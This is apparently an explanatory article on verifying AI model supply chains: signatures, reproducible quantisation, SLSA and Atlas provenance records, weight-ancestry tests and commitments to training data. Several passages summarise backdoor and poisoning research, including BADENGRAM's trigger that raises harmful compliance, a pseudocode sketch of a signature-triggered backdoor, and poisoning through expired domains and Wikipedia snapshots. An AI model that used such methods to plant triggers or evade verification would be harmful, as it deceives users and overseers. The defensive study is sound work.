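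It is harder to settle how urgent signing is. In most of the recorded attacks on model users, the victim downloaded an impostor's model, and someone who believes that Open-OSS is OpenAI is unlikely to look up OpenAI's signing identity first. Signatures would help such a user only if the hub checked them and displayed the signer's name prominently, as the Kaggle prototype was meant to do. But signing takes little effort, so doing it now doesn't much delay other work.

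### From "signed" to "safe"

People often treat a valid signature as a sign that a model is safe. The inference needs five premises:

1. The bytes are the ones that the signer signed.
2. The signer is the party that the user has in mind.
3. The signer controlled how the model was built.
4. The signer was honest and competent.
5. The signer's tests covered what the user will do with the model.

Cryptography best supports the premise that **the bytes match**. This matters because a tiny change to a model can do serious harm. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on, in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by retraining only about 33 million of its 176 billion weights, or 0.019%. The retrained weights belong to a few small components. These control how values from a large learned table, which the model looks up by short sequences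 of text, enter the rest of the computation.

They then gave the altered model harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, wrapped in text designed to get round the model's refusals. Without the trigger, a meaningless string of letters and digits, the altered model complied with 0.9% of them and the original with 1.7%. Adding the trigger raised the altered model's rate to 47.8%. On 100 ordinary factual questions, a version trained on a second test set scored 84%, against 87% for the original. A user who tried the altered model without knowing the trigger would have had little reason to suspect it.

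A signed manifest catches this change. Fogel and colleagues built a verifier that uses one, and it accepted the original model, rejected the altered one and identified exactly the six blocks of weights they had changed. Checking only the lookup table would have missed the attack, because the table was untouched. Fogel and colleagues state that the verifier can't detect a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it.

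**A signature does not prove that the signer is the party the user has in mind.** A certificate names an account, and accounts can change hands. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, lets developers publish from a linked GitHub repository without a password. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reported that anyone could publish to more than 1,500 packages by claiming the names of abandoned repositories. npm had tied publishing permissions to a repository's name instead of its permanent ID number. GitHub says it has fixed the flaw.

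The Kaggle design carries a similar risk because it signs with the uploader's hub account. Researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens in 2023, according to Meiklejohn and colleagues. On a hub that signed uploads automatically, anyone with one of those tokens could have obtained a valid signature in the owner's name.

Signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised hub altering a model, as CoSAI says it does, when someone other than the hub vouches for the publisher's identity. If the hub vouches for its own users, an intruder who took over its login system could sign as any of them, and the forgery would show only in the log.

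The signer may also not be the model's developer. NVIDIA's announcement illustrates its "Signed" badge with a page for Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signed that copy, so the signature shows that NVIDIA published the files. Users have to trust NVIDIA that they match the files Meta released.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer controlled the build, because an attacker who gets into a publisher's systems can let the publisher's own release process do the signing. This happened in December 2024 to Ultralytics, which makes widely used image-recognition software. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the first malicious releases came from the project's own release process and carried valid attestations, which correctly stated where the releases came from.

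The attackers later used a leaked token to upload more releases, which had no attestations. Investigators could therefore distinguish these from the earlier releases, so the signatures helped after the attack even though they hadn't prevented it.

Debian, a version of Linux, deals with this by building packages on its own machines from source code that approved contributors upload, so its signature covers a build it carried out itself. A model hub can't do the same because it has neither the lab's training data nor the money to repeat the training. CoSAI recommends that a lab sign a model as soon as training ends and again on publication, because an insider could alter it in between. That gives an insider less opportunity to alter the finished model, but it would not have exposed the ByteDance intern, who interfered with the training itself.

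CoSAI treats every signed statement as a claim by a named party, and users decide whether that party is honest and competent enough to believe. If a claim turns out to be false, they trust that party less in future. This gives an established lab a reason to be careful, but it has less effect on an uploader who can open another account.

A signature can help a publisher disown a file that someone else altered, but it also makes it harder for the publisher to deny having released a faulty one. CoSAI's claim that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" therefore seems backwards.

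Users might hope to check a publisher's honesty by testing the model, but there are limits to what testing can find. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied a client who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Their most general method uses digital signatures. The company hides a verification step in the model:

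```
read a message m and a signature s from fine details of the input x
if Verify(pk, m, s) accepts:  give the opposite answer
otherwise:                    give the original model's answer to x
```

The company holds the private key, so it can slightly alter any input to include a valid signature and flip the result. For example, a loan application that the model would reject could be approved after a change too small for anyone to notice. If the signature scheme is secure, no feasible amount of testing will find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, because a tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find one.

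Someone who inspected this model's internals might notice the verification step. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second construction that withstands inspection of the weights and training data. The company changes only the random numbers used in training, and nobody can efficiently distinguish them from honestly generated ones if a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe.

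The second proof applies to simple networks trained by a particular method, so it doesn't show that every backdoor in a large language model is undetectable, and testers do find some in practice. But the result means that no general test can replace trust in whoever trained the model.

A signature doesn't show that a model was tested for the user's intended purpose, and CoSAI says that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Publishers can also sign test results, such as a benchmark score. Users then know who reported the score and which files it applies to, which is better than an anonymous number on a web page.

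Suppose the lab signs a statement that its model read 97% of amounts correctly on a set of printed English invoices. The statement may be true, but many of the bank's suppliers send photographs of handwritten bills in Italian. And the lab tested the 16-bit model it released, while the bank runs a 4-bit copy that a stranger made and the bank then trained further.

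## Quantised, fine-tuned and merged copies of a signed model

The lab signs its 16-bit weights, but the bank downloads a 4-bit copy whose digest appears nowhere on the lab's manifest. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, describe how the two files are related:

```
Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)
```

T is the quantisation program, W the signed weights and Q the file that the bank downloads. The other inputs are:

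- θ, the recipe, which sets the number format of each tensor (one array of weights, such as a matrix in a layer).
- C, the calibration data, which are statistics on how much each weight matters. The quantiser collects them by running the model on sample text.
- M, the other files, such as the tokenizer, chat template and metadata.
- E, the build environment, which includes the version of the program, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the settings for floating-point arithmetic.

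The lab's signature fixes only W. Honest people who make different choices about the rest will get different files, so the bank can't tell from the signature which Q to accept.

The quantiser could sign the quantised model Q, but the signature would only show who published it. A quantiser who had planted a backdoor could also sign the altered file. To connect Q with the original model W, someone has to repeat the quantisation and check that the result matches Q bit for bit. This is called re-derivation. Programmers already do this with ordinary software by recompiling the source code and comparing the output with the published program. More than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian pass this test.

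A developer can also quantise its own models. IBM's *gguf* describes an automated process that converts, tests and publishes quantised Granite models. Someone who trusts IBM for W then doesn't have to trust anyone else for Q. But Liu and Tsai note that the quantiser is usually a third party.

### What popular quantised models disclose

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai studied the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face to see whether an outsider could obtain everything needed to repeat the quantisation. Two repositories had no model file, so they examined one representative file from each of the remaining 198, which came from 61 publishers.

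None of the 198 files recorded the build environment. GGUF has no field for it, so Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards. Nineteen cards gave the version of llama.cpp, the program most people use to make these files. None gave the compiler, processor type or rounding settings.

The sources were easier to find. For 148 repositories, both the full-precision weights and any calibration data were public. This is an upper bound because it counts the public weights of whatever base model a repository names, which are the wrong weights if the publisher fine-tuned that base before quantising it. Only 111 repositories offered a full-precision file of their own.

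The score of 0 out of 198 measures poor record-keeping. Someone who guessed the missing details might still reproduce a file, so Liu and Tsai tried doing this.

### Repeating the quantisation

They chose four repositories from one publisher, bartowski, whose model cards give more detail than most. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three sizes of Qwen3.5, each with a 4-bit and an 8-bit file. They reproduced one of the eight files using only the information in the cards.

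Part of the problem was the recipe. The cards gave the name of a standard preset, but for the Qwen3.5 models the publisher had departed from it, keeping some tensors at 32 bits and giving others 5, 6 or 8. The other problem was a compiler setting called floating-point contraction. The smallest Qwen3.5 model has 335 tensors, and this is how many of them matched in its 4-bit file:

| Where Liu and Tsai rebuilt the file | Standard preset | Publisher's recipe |
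|---|---|---|
| ARM processor, default settings | 140 | 193 |
| ARM processor, contraction off | 260 | 335 |
| x86 processor | 260 | 335 |

The x86 builds had contraction off by default, so they needed only the recipe. A verifier can read the recipe from the published file's header, which lists the format of every tensor.

With both details supplied, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86 and five on ARM. Two of the ARM failures were caused by a single tensor containing blocks of zeros, for which the two processors stored different codes that both mean zero. The 4-bit version of the older Qwen2.5 model matched on neither processor. The version of llama.cpp used to make it adapted to the instructions available on the publisher's processor, and none of the six configurations that Liu and Tsai tried matched more than 170 of the file's 339 tensors.

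The same publisher's 4-bit copy of an IBM Granite model also matched completely once its recipe was added. These results are encouraging for recent files, but they come from one unusually open publisher. Nobody has measured how many of the other repositories would pass.

### How rounding changes the stored weights

llama.cpp divides weights into small blocks. Each block has a scale and each weight has a short code, and the program recovers an approximate weight by multiplying the two (some formats also subtract an offset). To choose the scale, it tries several candidates and keeps the one with the smallest total error.

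That calculation contains many steps of the form a × b + c. Some processors can do this in one instruction and round only at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. Rounding it to 1.02 before subtracting gives 0, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0001.

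When two scales fit a block almost equally well, such a tiny difference can decide which one the program keeps, and that choice affects the codes of the whole block. For example, suppose the candidate scales are 0.100 and 0.105 and one of the weights is 0.26. Dividing by the first scale gives 2.6, which the program stores as 3. Dividing by the second gives about 2.48, which it stores as 2.

In contraction, a compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one operation. The compiler did this by default on the ARM machine but not on the x86 machine, so the same program produced different files from the same weights. Repeating the job on the same machine always gave the same bytes. In a separate test of four file types, turning contraction off made the files of each type identical on both machines.

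An outside developer had already reported the effect and proposed turning contraction off for everyone. The change seems to have almost no effect on how well a model predicts text. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, Liu and Tsai measured a perplexity (a score for predicting text, where lower is better) of 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with it on, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The proposal was still open in September 2026.

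### Why the calibration data have to be published

Liu and Tsai used the publisher's own calibration file in these tests. They also tried to recreate it from the same model and sample text, using the stated version of llama.cpp. The new file had the same 186 entries and token counts, but none of the 186 sets of values matched exactly.

The typical difference was about 5 parts in 100,000. The ARM and x86 results also differed from each other, and turning contraction off didn't help. The publisher presumably computed the values in a way Liu and Tsai didn't test, perhaps on a GPU.

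The differences were small, but when Liu and Tsai quantised the model with their own calibration file, 141 of its 335 tensors changed. A publisher who wants others to check a quantised model therefore has to release the calibration file and state its digest, because naming the text isn't enough.

### Why a near match is not enough

A verifier who can't reproduce the environment might be tempted to accept a file that nearly matches their own rebuild. Untampered rebuilds of the 1.5-billion-weight model with and without contraction differed in 0.22% of the weights, usually by very little. Changing a 4-bit code by one step typically moved a weight about 20 times as far, so crude tampering is noticeable.

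Careful tampering can evade a check that tolerates small numerical differences, though an exact comparison catches it. A verifier that allowed for all the differences Liu and Tsai measured between environments would have missed up to about 2 million one-step changes. They also altered the numbers that represent a single word, keeping every change below the detection threshold, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

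Checking a random sample of blocks has a different weakness. If m of a file's N blocks are altered and the verifier re-derives k of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is

```
1 − (N−m choose k) / (N choose k)   ≥   1 − e^(−km/N)
```

A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker altered 100 of them, the verifier would have to check roughly 810,000 to be 95% sure of finding one. The verifier would also need to download all of W to confirm that the inputs were genuine, so repeating the whole job makes more sense.

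### A signed manifest for quantised models

Liu and Tsai propose that quantisers sign a manifest of their inputs, listing the digest of W, the recipe, the digest of the calibration file, the build environment and the other files. Independent rebuilders would repeat the quantisation and publish signed results in a transparency log. The bank could then look up the result without downloading the lab's 60 gigabytes. One honest rebuilder could expose a false file, and anyone who doubted a reported mismatch could rerun the job.

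Even an exact match leaves several openings for an attacker:

- **The original weights may be malicious.** An honest quantisation of a poisoned model reproduces perfectly. The harm may not even be visible in the original, since Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that an attacker can prepare a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after someone converts it to GGUF.
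- **The quantiser may have chosen the calibration data to cause harm.** The manifest shows which data the quantiser used but not whether they were suitable.
- **The quantiser may have altered the weights before quantising them.** Quantisers usually start by converting the developer's files into a 16-bit GGUF file, and Liu and Tsai treated that file as W. They repeated the conversion for one model and got an exact match, but a verifier would have to do so every time to trace a file back to the lab.
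- **The attack may lie outside the weights.** The trial compared only tensors, so the bank would have to check the rest of the file separately to catch tricks like Mir2k's.

### Build records for fine-tuning and merging

Re-derivation works for quantisation because the program gives the same output whenever all its inputs and settings are the same. In practice, repeating a training run doesn't give the same output, so nobody can check the bank's fine-tuned model this way. The alternative is a signed record of the training run.

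in-toto is an open-source framework for making such records about software. As in-toto's *Statement layer specification* sets out, a statement names one or more artefacts by their digests and says what type of claim follows. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) provides a format for claims about how someone built an artefact. It has fields for the type of build, the settings, the inputs and the builder, the party or system that ran the build.

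Suppose the bank's invoice model struggles with Italian. A university has fine-tuned the lab's original model on Italian text, and the bank decides to merge the two. Merging combines the weights of existing models without further training, often by averaging them. The bank expands its 4-bit weights to 16 bits and takes 60% of each weight from its own model and 40% from the university's. The new model then has two parents:

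```
lab's model ──► 4-bit copy ──► invoice model A ──┐
     │                                           ├──► merged model
     └───────────────────────► Italian model B ──┘
```

Put simply, the record for the last step would look like this:

```
subject:         merged model                digest dM
claim type:      SLSA provenance, version 1
build type:      weighted average
parameters:      0.6 × A + 0.4 × B
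dependencies:    A, invoice model            digest dA
                 B, Italian model            digest dB
                 merging program             digest dP
builder:         the bank's build server
signature:       made with the builder's key
```

To go back further, an auditor would look for a record whose subject has the digest dA and another for dB. If the university never published a record for dB, the auditor cannot trace that side past B.

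Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and SLSA can represent only artefacts with a single parent. This seems too strong, because SLSA's dependencies are a list, which can include two models. They argue more convincingly that organisations have no agreed rules about what each should disclose, in how much detail and to whom, and that many have commercial or legal reasons to disclose little. Liu and Tsai similarly find that SLSA can record a quantiser's calibration data and build environment but doesn't require either.

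### If the builder lies

Suppose the bank hires an outside company to do the merge. The company secretly mixes in 5% of a third model, then signs a record that lists only A and B. The signature is valid and the digest of the merged model is correct.

The documentation for these formats doesn't claim that they prevent this. According to *package v1*, the documentation of in-toto's software library, the accuracy and completeness of the build description depend on the builder's identity. An older version of the SLSA specification says more bluntly that there is "no option but to trust the builder".

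The false record still proves that someone with the company's key made this claim about this exact file. It also gives the bank something to test. A weighted average is simple arithmetic, so the bank could repeat the merge with the listed models and program, and the result would not match. (The bank would have to control rounding here too.)

It couldn't do the same if the company had lied about fine-tuning, for instance by leaving a dataset off the list. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore recommend separating the steps in a model's history that others can repeat exactly, such as preparing data or quantising, from those they can't, so that only the latter would depend on the builder's word.

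Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, try to make the builder's word less important. In their system, software on the training machine observes the work and writes the record automatically:

1. It computes the digest of every model and dataset that enters the process, and checks their earlier records.
2. It runs the training code in an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine.
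3. It records what happened, including the settings and the digests of the outputs.
4. It adds the digest of each input's own record.
5. It signs the result with a key generated by the hardware and sends it to a transparency log.

The fourth step links the records into a chain. If someone later changed the Italian model's record, its digest would no longer match the one stored in the merged model's record. A verifier first checks the signatures and digests, then checks whether each process ran as expected, and then follows the chain as far back as its own rules require.

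With Atlas, a dishonest employee can't simply type in a false list of datasets. But the bank still has to trust the hardware, the people who run the log and the software that makes the records. Atlas also can't detect poisoning that happened before a dataset arrived.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas while fine-tuning two fairly small models, BERT and a model that ranks search results. It added less than 8% to training time, though they call these performance results preliminary. The hardware didn't yet fully protect work on GPUs, where most large models are trained. The team left tracking combined models to future work, so Atlas has not been shown to handle the bank's merge.

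### Inferring ancestry from the weights

Most models already in circulation have no such records. If the university's model came with no history, the bank could still compare its weights with the lab's, because fine-tuning moves most weights only slightly. Comparing digests would not help, because fine-tuning changes the digest completely.

Someone who wants to hide where a model came from can easily defeat a simple comparison of weights by reordering the neurons inside each layer, along with their connections. The model behaves exactly as before, but its weights no longer line up with the original's. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a test that this reordering doesn't affect.

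The test works on residual networks, which include nearly all current language models. Each block in such a network computes a correction and adds it to its input. Part of the block multiplies by one matrix, W_in, applies a simple function and multiplies by a second matrix, W_out. Thakur and Khoury ignore the function in between and compute

```
P = W_out · W_in
R = P − (tr(P) / d) · I
```

Here d is the number of rows in P, tr(P) is the sum of the entries on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For example:

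```
P = | −3   1 |      tr(P) / d = −4 / 2 = −2      R = | −1   1 |
    |  2  −1 |                                       |  2   1 |
```

Reordering the neurons changes W_in and W_out in ways that cancel out, so P stays the same. The subtraction is there because training tends to build up the diagonal of P in any residual network, even in unrelated models. The remainder, R, is specific to a model and its relatives.

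The test then measures how similar each block's R is to those of the other model's blocks, finds the best pairing and averages the results. Identical models score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. To set a threshold, the verifier scores the reference model against independently trained models, and counts two models as related only if their score is higher than all of these scores.

Thakur and Khoury first tested 52 pairs of small networks, of which 30 were related, and then 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million weights, of which 21 were related. In both sets, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. Among the language models, the averages were:

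| How the second model was made | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with a small add-on (LoRA), then merged | 3 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned in full | 3 | 0.980 |
| Pruned, with 30–70% of weights removed | 9 | 0.937 |
| Distilled | 3 | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 |

Distillation trains a new model to imitate an old one's outputs. The new model starts from fresh weights, so a weight comparison scores it as unrelated to the old model, however similar their answers are, and only a record can show where it came from.

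They also compared Meta's LLaMA-2 with ten public models of about the same size. Two fine-tuned versions, Llama-2-chat and Vicuna, scored above 0.99. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored 0.336. The seven unrelated models scored far lower. The paper says they were all below 0.00005 in absolute value, but its table gives 0.0004 for one of them.

Merged models fall in between. In a separate test on small networks, the score rose steadily with the share of weights that came from the reference model. The score doesn't show where each part of a model came from.

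The test needs the full weights of both models, which must have the same number of layers and the same width. It also needs independently trained models for comparison, which are hard to find for many designs. With seven of them, as for LLaMA-2, the test can't formally put the chance of a false match below one in eight, even though the gap between the scores was very large. It also can't tell which of two related models came first.

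A determined cheat may also be able to beat the similarity test. On small networks, Thakur and Khoury adjusted a copy's weights until its similarity score was as low as an unrelated model's, which raised the copy's error by only 1.5%. Nobody knows how well this would work on a large model.

The test is most useful to the bank for checking a doubtful record. If the university says it started from the lab's model and the score is close to zero, the claim is probably false. A high score does not rule out tampering, because a copy with a backdoor is still closely related to the original. *BADENGRAM*, for example, added a backdoor by retraining so few of the model's weights that the score would probably hardly change.

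### When the base is intact but the model has changed

Even perfect knowledge of a model's ancestry doesn't tell the bank how the latest version behaves. An unusual method of updating quantised models is an especially clear example. Each 4-bit code stands for a small range of values that all round to it. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model by moving each weight only within its range, so its code stays the same.

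The changes go in a separate file. Rounding the updated weights again with the original scales gives the original codes, and deleting the separate file restores the original model. The bank could therefore teach a model about its suppliers and still show that the base was the one the quantiser signed.

But the model that answers the clerk's questions is the base plus the update, and Liu and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the base's test results carry over to it. In one series of six updates, accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense reasoning test, fell by 8.2 percentage points after the first.

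The bank would have to run its own tests on the combination and attach the results to the digests of both files. The base's digest would stay the same however much the update changed the model's answers.

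## Commitments to training data

A build record can identify a model's training data by digest, but many datasets don't exist as files that anyone can hash. Their maintainers instead publish lists of image URLs with captions, and developers download the images from the websites that host them. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion entries, and its images would fill several hundred terabytes. Maintainers choose this format to save storage or to avoid distributing private or copyrighted images.

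A maintainer can sign the list of image addresses and captions, but the signature doesn't cover the images. Whoever controls a website can replace its images at any time without changing the list.

### Buying expired domains

When a website owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can buy it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could use this to poison a dataset, or insert harmful examples into it. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed names to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

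They tested the effect by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of the dataset and training a model on the result. Their attempts to make the model misclassify a particular picture succeeded 60% of the time, and their attempts to make a safety filter flag a particular picture as obscene succeeded more than 90% of the time.

To find out whether developers still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six lapsed domain names from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They served no images, and they found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

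The defence is to publish a digest of each image beside its address:

```
published entry:   address, caption, h = H(image when collected)
at download:       keep the new image x only if H(x) = h
```

This check stops the attack completely, because a replaced image has a different digest. But it also rejects every image that someone has resized, cropped or recompressed for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues had an original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million still had the same digest. A developer who enforced the check would have lost 62% of the available images.

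One way to keep more of them is to use a perceptual hash, which is the same or similar for pictures that look alike. The maintainers of COYO-700M, another list of web images, publish perceptual hashes. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the published one, so these hashes offer little protection. Gan and Ghodsi hash an image's decoded pixels instead of its file, so the digest stays the same if the same pixels are saved in another format but changes if the image is resized.

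After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets gained SHA-256 digests of their images, and the most popular download tool, img2dataset, gained an option to check them. Two older face datasets had included digests for years, but most of the scripts used to download them did not check the digests. Three large datasets released after the warning had no digests.

### Signing a dataset made of many files

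C2PA, an industry coalition, publishes a standard for signed records called Content Credentials, which it designed for photographs and video. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends Content Credentials to datasets. If a dataset is a single file, its publisher makes one credential that contains the file's digest.

The publisher of a dataset with many files can make a top-level credential that lists each file as an ingredient. Photographs that already have credentials keep them. The publisher can also put the address and digest of every file into one array, which C2PA calls a collection data hash. This array is much like the list that Carlini and colleagues recommend, but signed. Text and binary files can't hold an embedded credential, so the publisher stores it in a separate file.

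Developers usually divide a dataset into parts for training, testing and evaluation. C2PA recommends a credential for each part because an attacker can do harm by moving examples between parts or changing the order in which the model sees them. For example, if someone copied the bank's test invoices into its training data, the model's test score would overstate how well it handles new invoices.

When the bank fine-tunes its model, the new model's credential would list the 4-bit base model and the invoice dataset as ingredients. As with a build record, the signer could leave something out.

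### Poisoned data with a correct digest

A digest can't help if the maintainer computed it from data that were already bad. Many language datasets draw on Wikipedia, which asks developers to use its twice-monthly snapshots instead of crawling the live site. The snapshot programs copy articles in order of ID number, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when each article would be copied, usually to within 30 minutes.

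An attacker could insert false text into a Wikipedia article shortly before it is copied into a snapshot. Moderators might remove the text from the live article within the hour, but it would stay in the snapshot, and everyone who downloaded the snapshot would find its digest correct. Without making any edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that such an attack could reach 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia did nothing else to stop it. Wikipedia would probably block anyone who made so many edits. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply moderators' corrections before releasing it, which would catch about 90% of the malicious edits that moderators eventually revert.

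An attacker may need far less than 6.5%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began like an ordinary document, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens (the units in which a model reads text). The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise.

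The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the same number of poisoned examples may not suffice for a subtler attack or a much larger model. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In another test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, but this effect slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

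If a dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, a correct digest shows only that a user has the same 250 documents as everyone else. The digests become more useful once somebody identifies the poisoned documents, because each trainer can look for them in its own records. Outsiders who want to know whether a model was trained on them have to ask the trainer, and they need a way to check the answer.

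### Committing to a billion documents

Suppose the lab trained its model on a billion documents. It could publish a digest of each one, but with SHA-256 the digests would take up 32 gigabytes. Anyone could also check whether the lab used a particular document by hashing it and looking for the digest in the list, and labs usually treat their choice of data as a trade secret.

The lab can instead publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the data so that the lab can later prove claims about them. The 32-byte root of a Merkle tree over all the documents can serve as the commitment, and the lab can publish it with the model. If the lab later added, removed or altered a document, the root would no longer match.

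A newspaper might then ask whether the lab used one of its articles. If so, the lab can send an inclusion proof, with one digest for each level of the tree:

```
2^29 = 536,870,912   <   1,000,000,000   ≤   2^30 = 1,073,741,824

30 levels × 32 bytes = 960 bytes
```

The newspaper checks the proof against the published root. The proof also reveals a little about the rest of the data, because it contains the digest of a neighbouring document. Anyone who guesses that document's contents can hash them to confirm the guess.

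### Proving that a document was left out

The lab is more likely to want to prove that it didn't use the article. An ordinary Merkle tree doesn't help, because the article could be anywhere among the billion entries, and the lab would have to reveal all of them to prove it was absent. Meiklejohn and colleagues solve this by giving each possible entry only one possible position in the tree.

Real entries would have long codes, but four bits are enough to show the idea. Suppose the lab's data consist of four entries with the codes 0010, 0111, 1100 and 1101. Each node in the tree has a label, which is the longest beginning that all the entries below it share:

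```
              (empty)
            /         \
          0            110
        /   \         /    \
     0010   0111   1100    1101
```

A node's digest covers its own label and the labels and digests of its two children. To prove that 0100 is absent, the lab shows node 0, the labels and digests of its children, and the label and digest of node 110. The verifier computes the digest of node 0, then the root digest, and compares the root digest with the published one.

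If they match, the labels are genuine, so every entry that starts with 0 must lie under 0010 or 0111. The code 0100 starts with neither, so it isn't in the tree. The proof stays short however many entries there are.

This version reveals the codes of neighbouring entries. If the codes come directly from the documents, a competitor could send many queries and piece together what the lab has. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore use a zero-knowledge set, a structure that lets the lab answer queries about one document while revealing nothing about the others. It changes where each document D goes and what the tree stores there:

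```
place in the tree:   d = H( VRF(sk, D) )
stored value:        h = H( D, r ),   with a fresh random number r
```

Because of r, nobody can test a guess about a stored value by hashing a suspected document. VRF stands for verifiable random function. Its output looks random to everyone except the holder of the private key sk, so the places in the tree reveal nothing about the documents. The holder can nevertheless prove that an output is correct. The version that Meiklejohn and colleagues use works like this:

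```
public key:    pk = g^sk
output for D:  y  = H1(D)^sk
proof:         pick a random k
               s = H2( D, g^k, H1(D)^k )
               t = k − sk·s
check:         s = H2( D, g^t · pk^s, H1(D)^t · y^s )
```

Here g is a fixed element of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work out x from g^x. H1 turns a document into a group element, and H2 turns its inputs into a number. For an honest proof, g^t · pk^s equals g^(k − sk·s) · g^(sk·s), which is g^k. The same cancellation turns the last term into H1(D)^k, so the verifier feeds H2 the same inputs as the lab and gets the same s. If the lab gave a false y to point to an empty place in the tree, the check would fail.

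Meiklejohn and colleagues estimated the time required using Parakeet, software built for WhatsApp that implements a similar structure. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and proving or checking that an entry was present or absent took tens of microseconds. They couldn't test more entries because the structure had to fit in memory, but they expect that a version on disk could handle billions. At the same speed, committing to a billion entries would take about 16 minutes, a trivial amount of time compared with training a model.

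### Why a near copy escapes

All these proofs concern exact bytes. Here are the SHA-256 digests of a sentence with and without its full stop:

```
The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog     d7a8fbb3…37c9e592
The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog.    ef537f25…8635fb6c
```

If the lab trained on the version with the full stop, it could truthfully prove that the version without it was absent from the training data. The verifiable random function would place the two versions at unrelated positions in the tree, so the proof wouldn't reveal that a near copy existed.

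This can easily happen by accident. Developers routinely strip menus, adverts and extra spaces from web pages before training, so the text in the lab's tree may differ from the text in the newspaper's archive. Another website may have reposted the article with a new headline. A dishonest lab could change one character in every document before committing to the documents and training on them. It could then prove that any original someone asked about was absent from the tree.

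The lab could commit to single sentences after removing punctuation and converting them to lowercase. That would catch many lightly edited copies, but multiply the number of entries and still miss a paraphrase or a translation. A proof of inclusion is therefore much stronger evidence than a proof of absence. It shows that the lab committed to the article, whereas a proof of absence leaves open whether the lab had almost the same text.

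### From committed data to a trained model

Even a perfect search of the tree would show only what the lab committed to. The lab could build its tree from a billion licensed documents and train the model on a different billion. Meiklejohn and colleagues say that proofs against a commitment are meaningful only if the commitment describes the data the trainer used.

In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to make that connection, which they called a proof of training data. As Meiklejohn and colleagues describe it, the trainer gives a verifier a transcript of the training run, which should convince the verifier that a particular algorithm produced the model from a particular dataset with particular settings. However, the verifier has to see the whole dataset. A lab might agree to show its data to a regulator that keeps it confidential, but would be unlikely to show it to a newspaper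 that may sue.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the problem, because it convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. To prove that it trained a model correctly, the lab would write the training run as a very large system of equations and prove that it knows documents and weights that satisfy all of them. For every training step, the equations have to cover running the model on some text, working out how each weight contributed to the model's errors, and adjusting the weights.

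The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which the trainer commits to the dataset and the weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request the result of any function they choose. In principle, they could choose one that searches for near copies, which the tree can't do.

The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to prove training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system for proving training, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier much smaller than a modern language model. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. A 2025 review by Meiklejohn and colleagues found no system shown to handle large models with reasonable proof sizes and running times.

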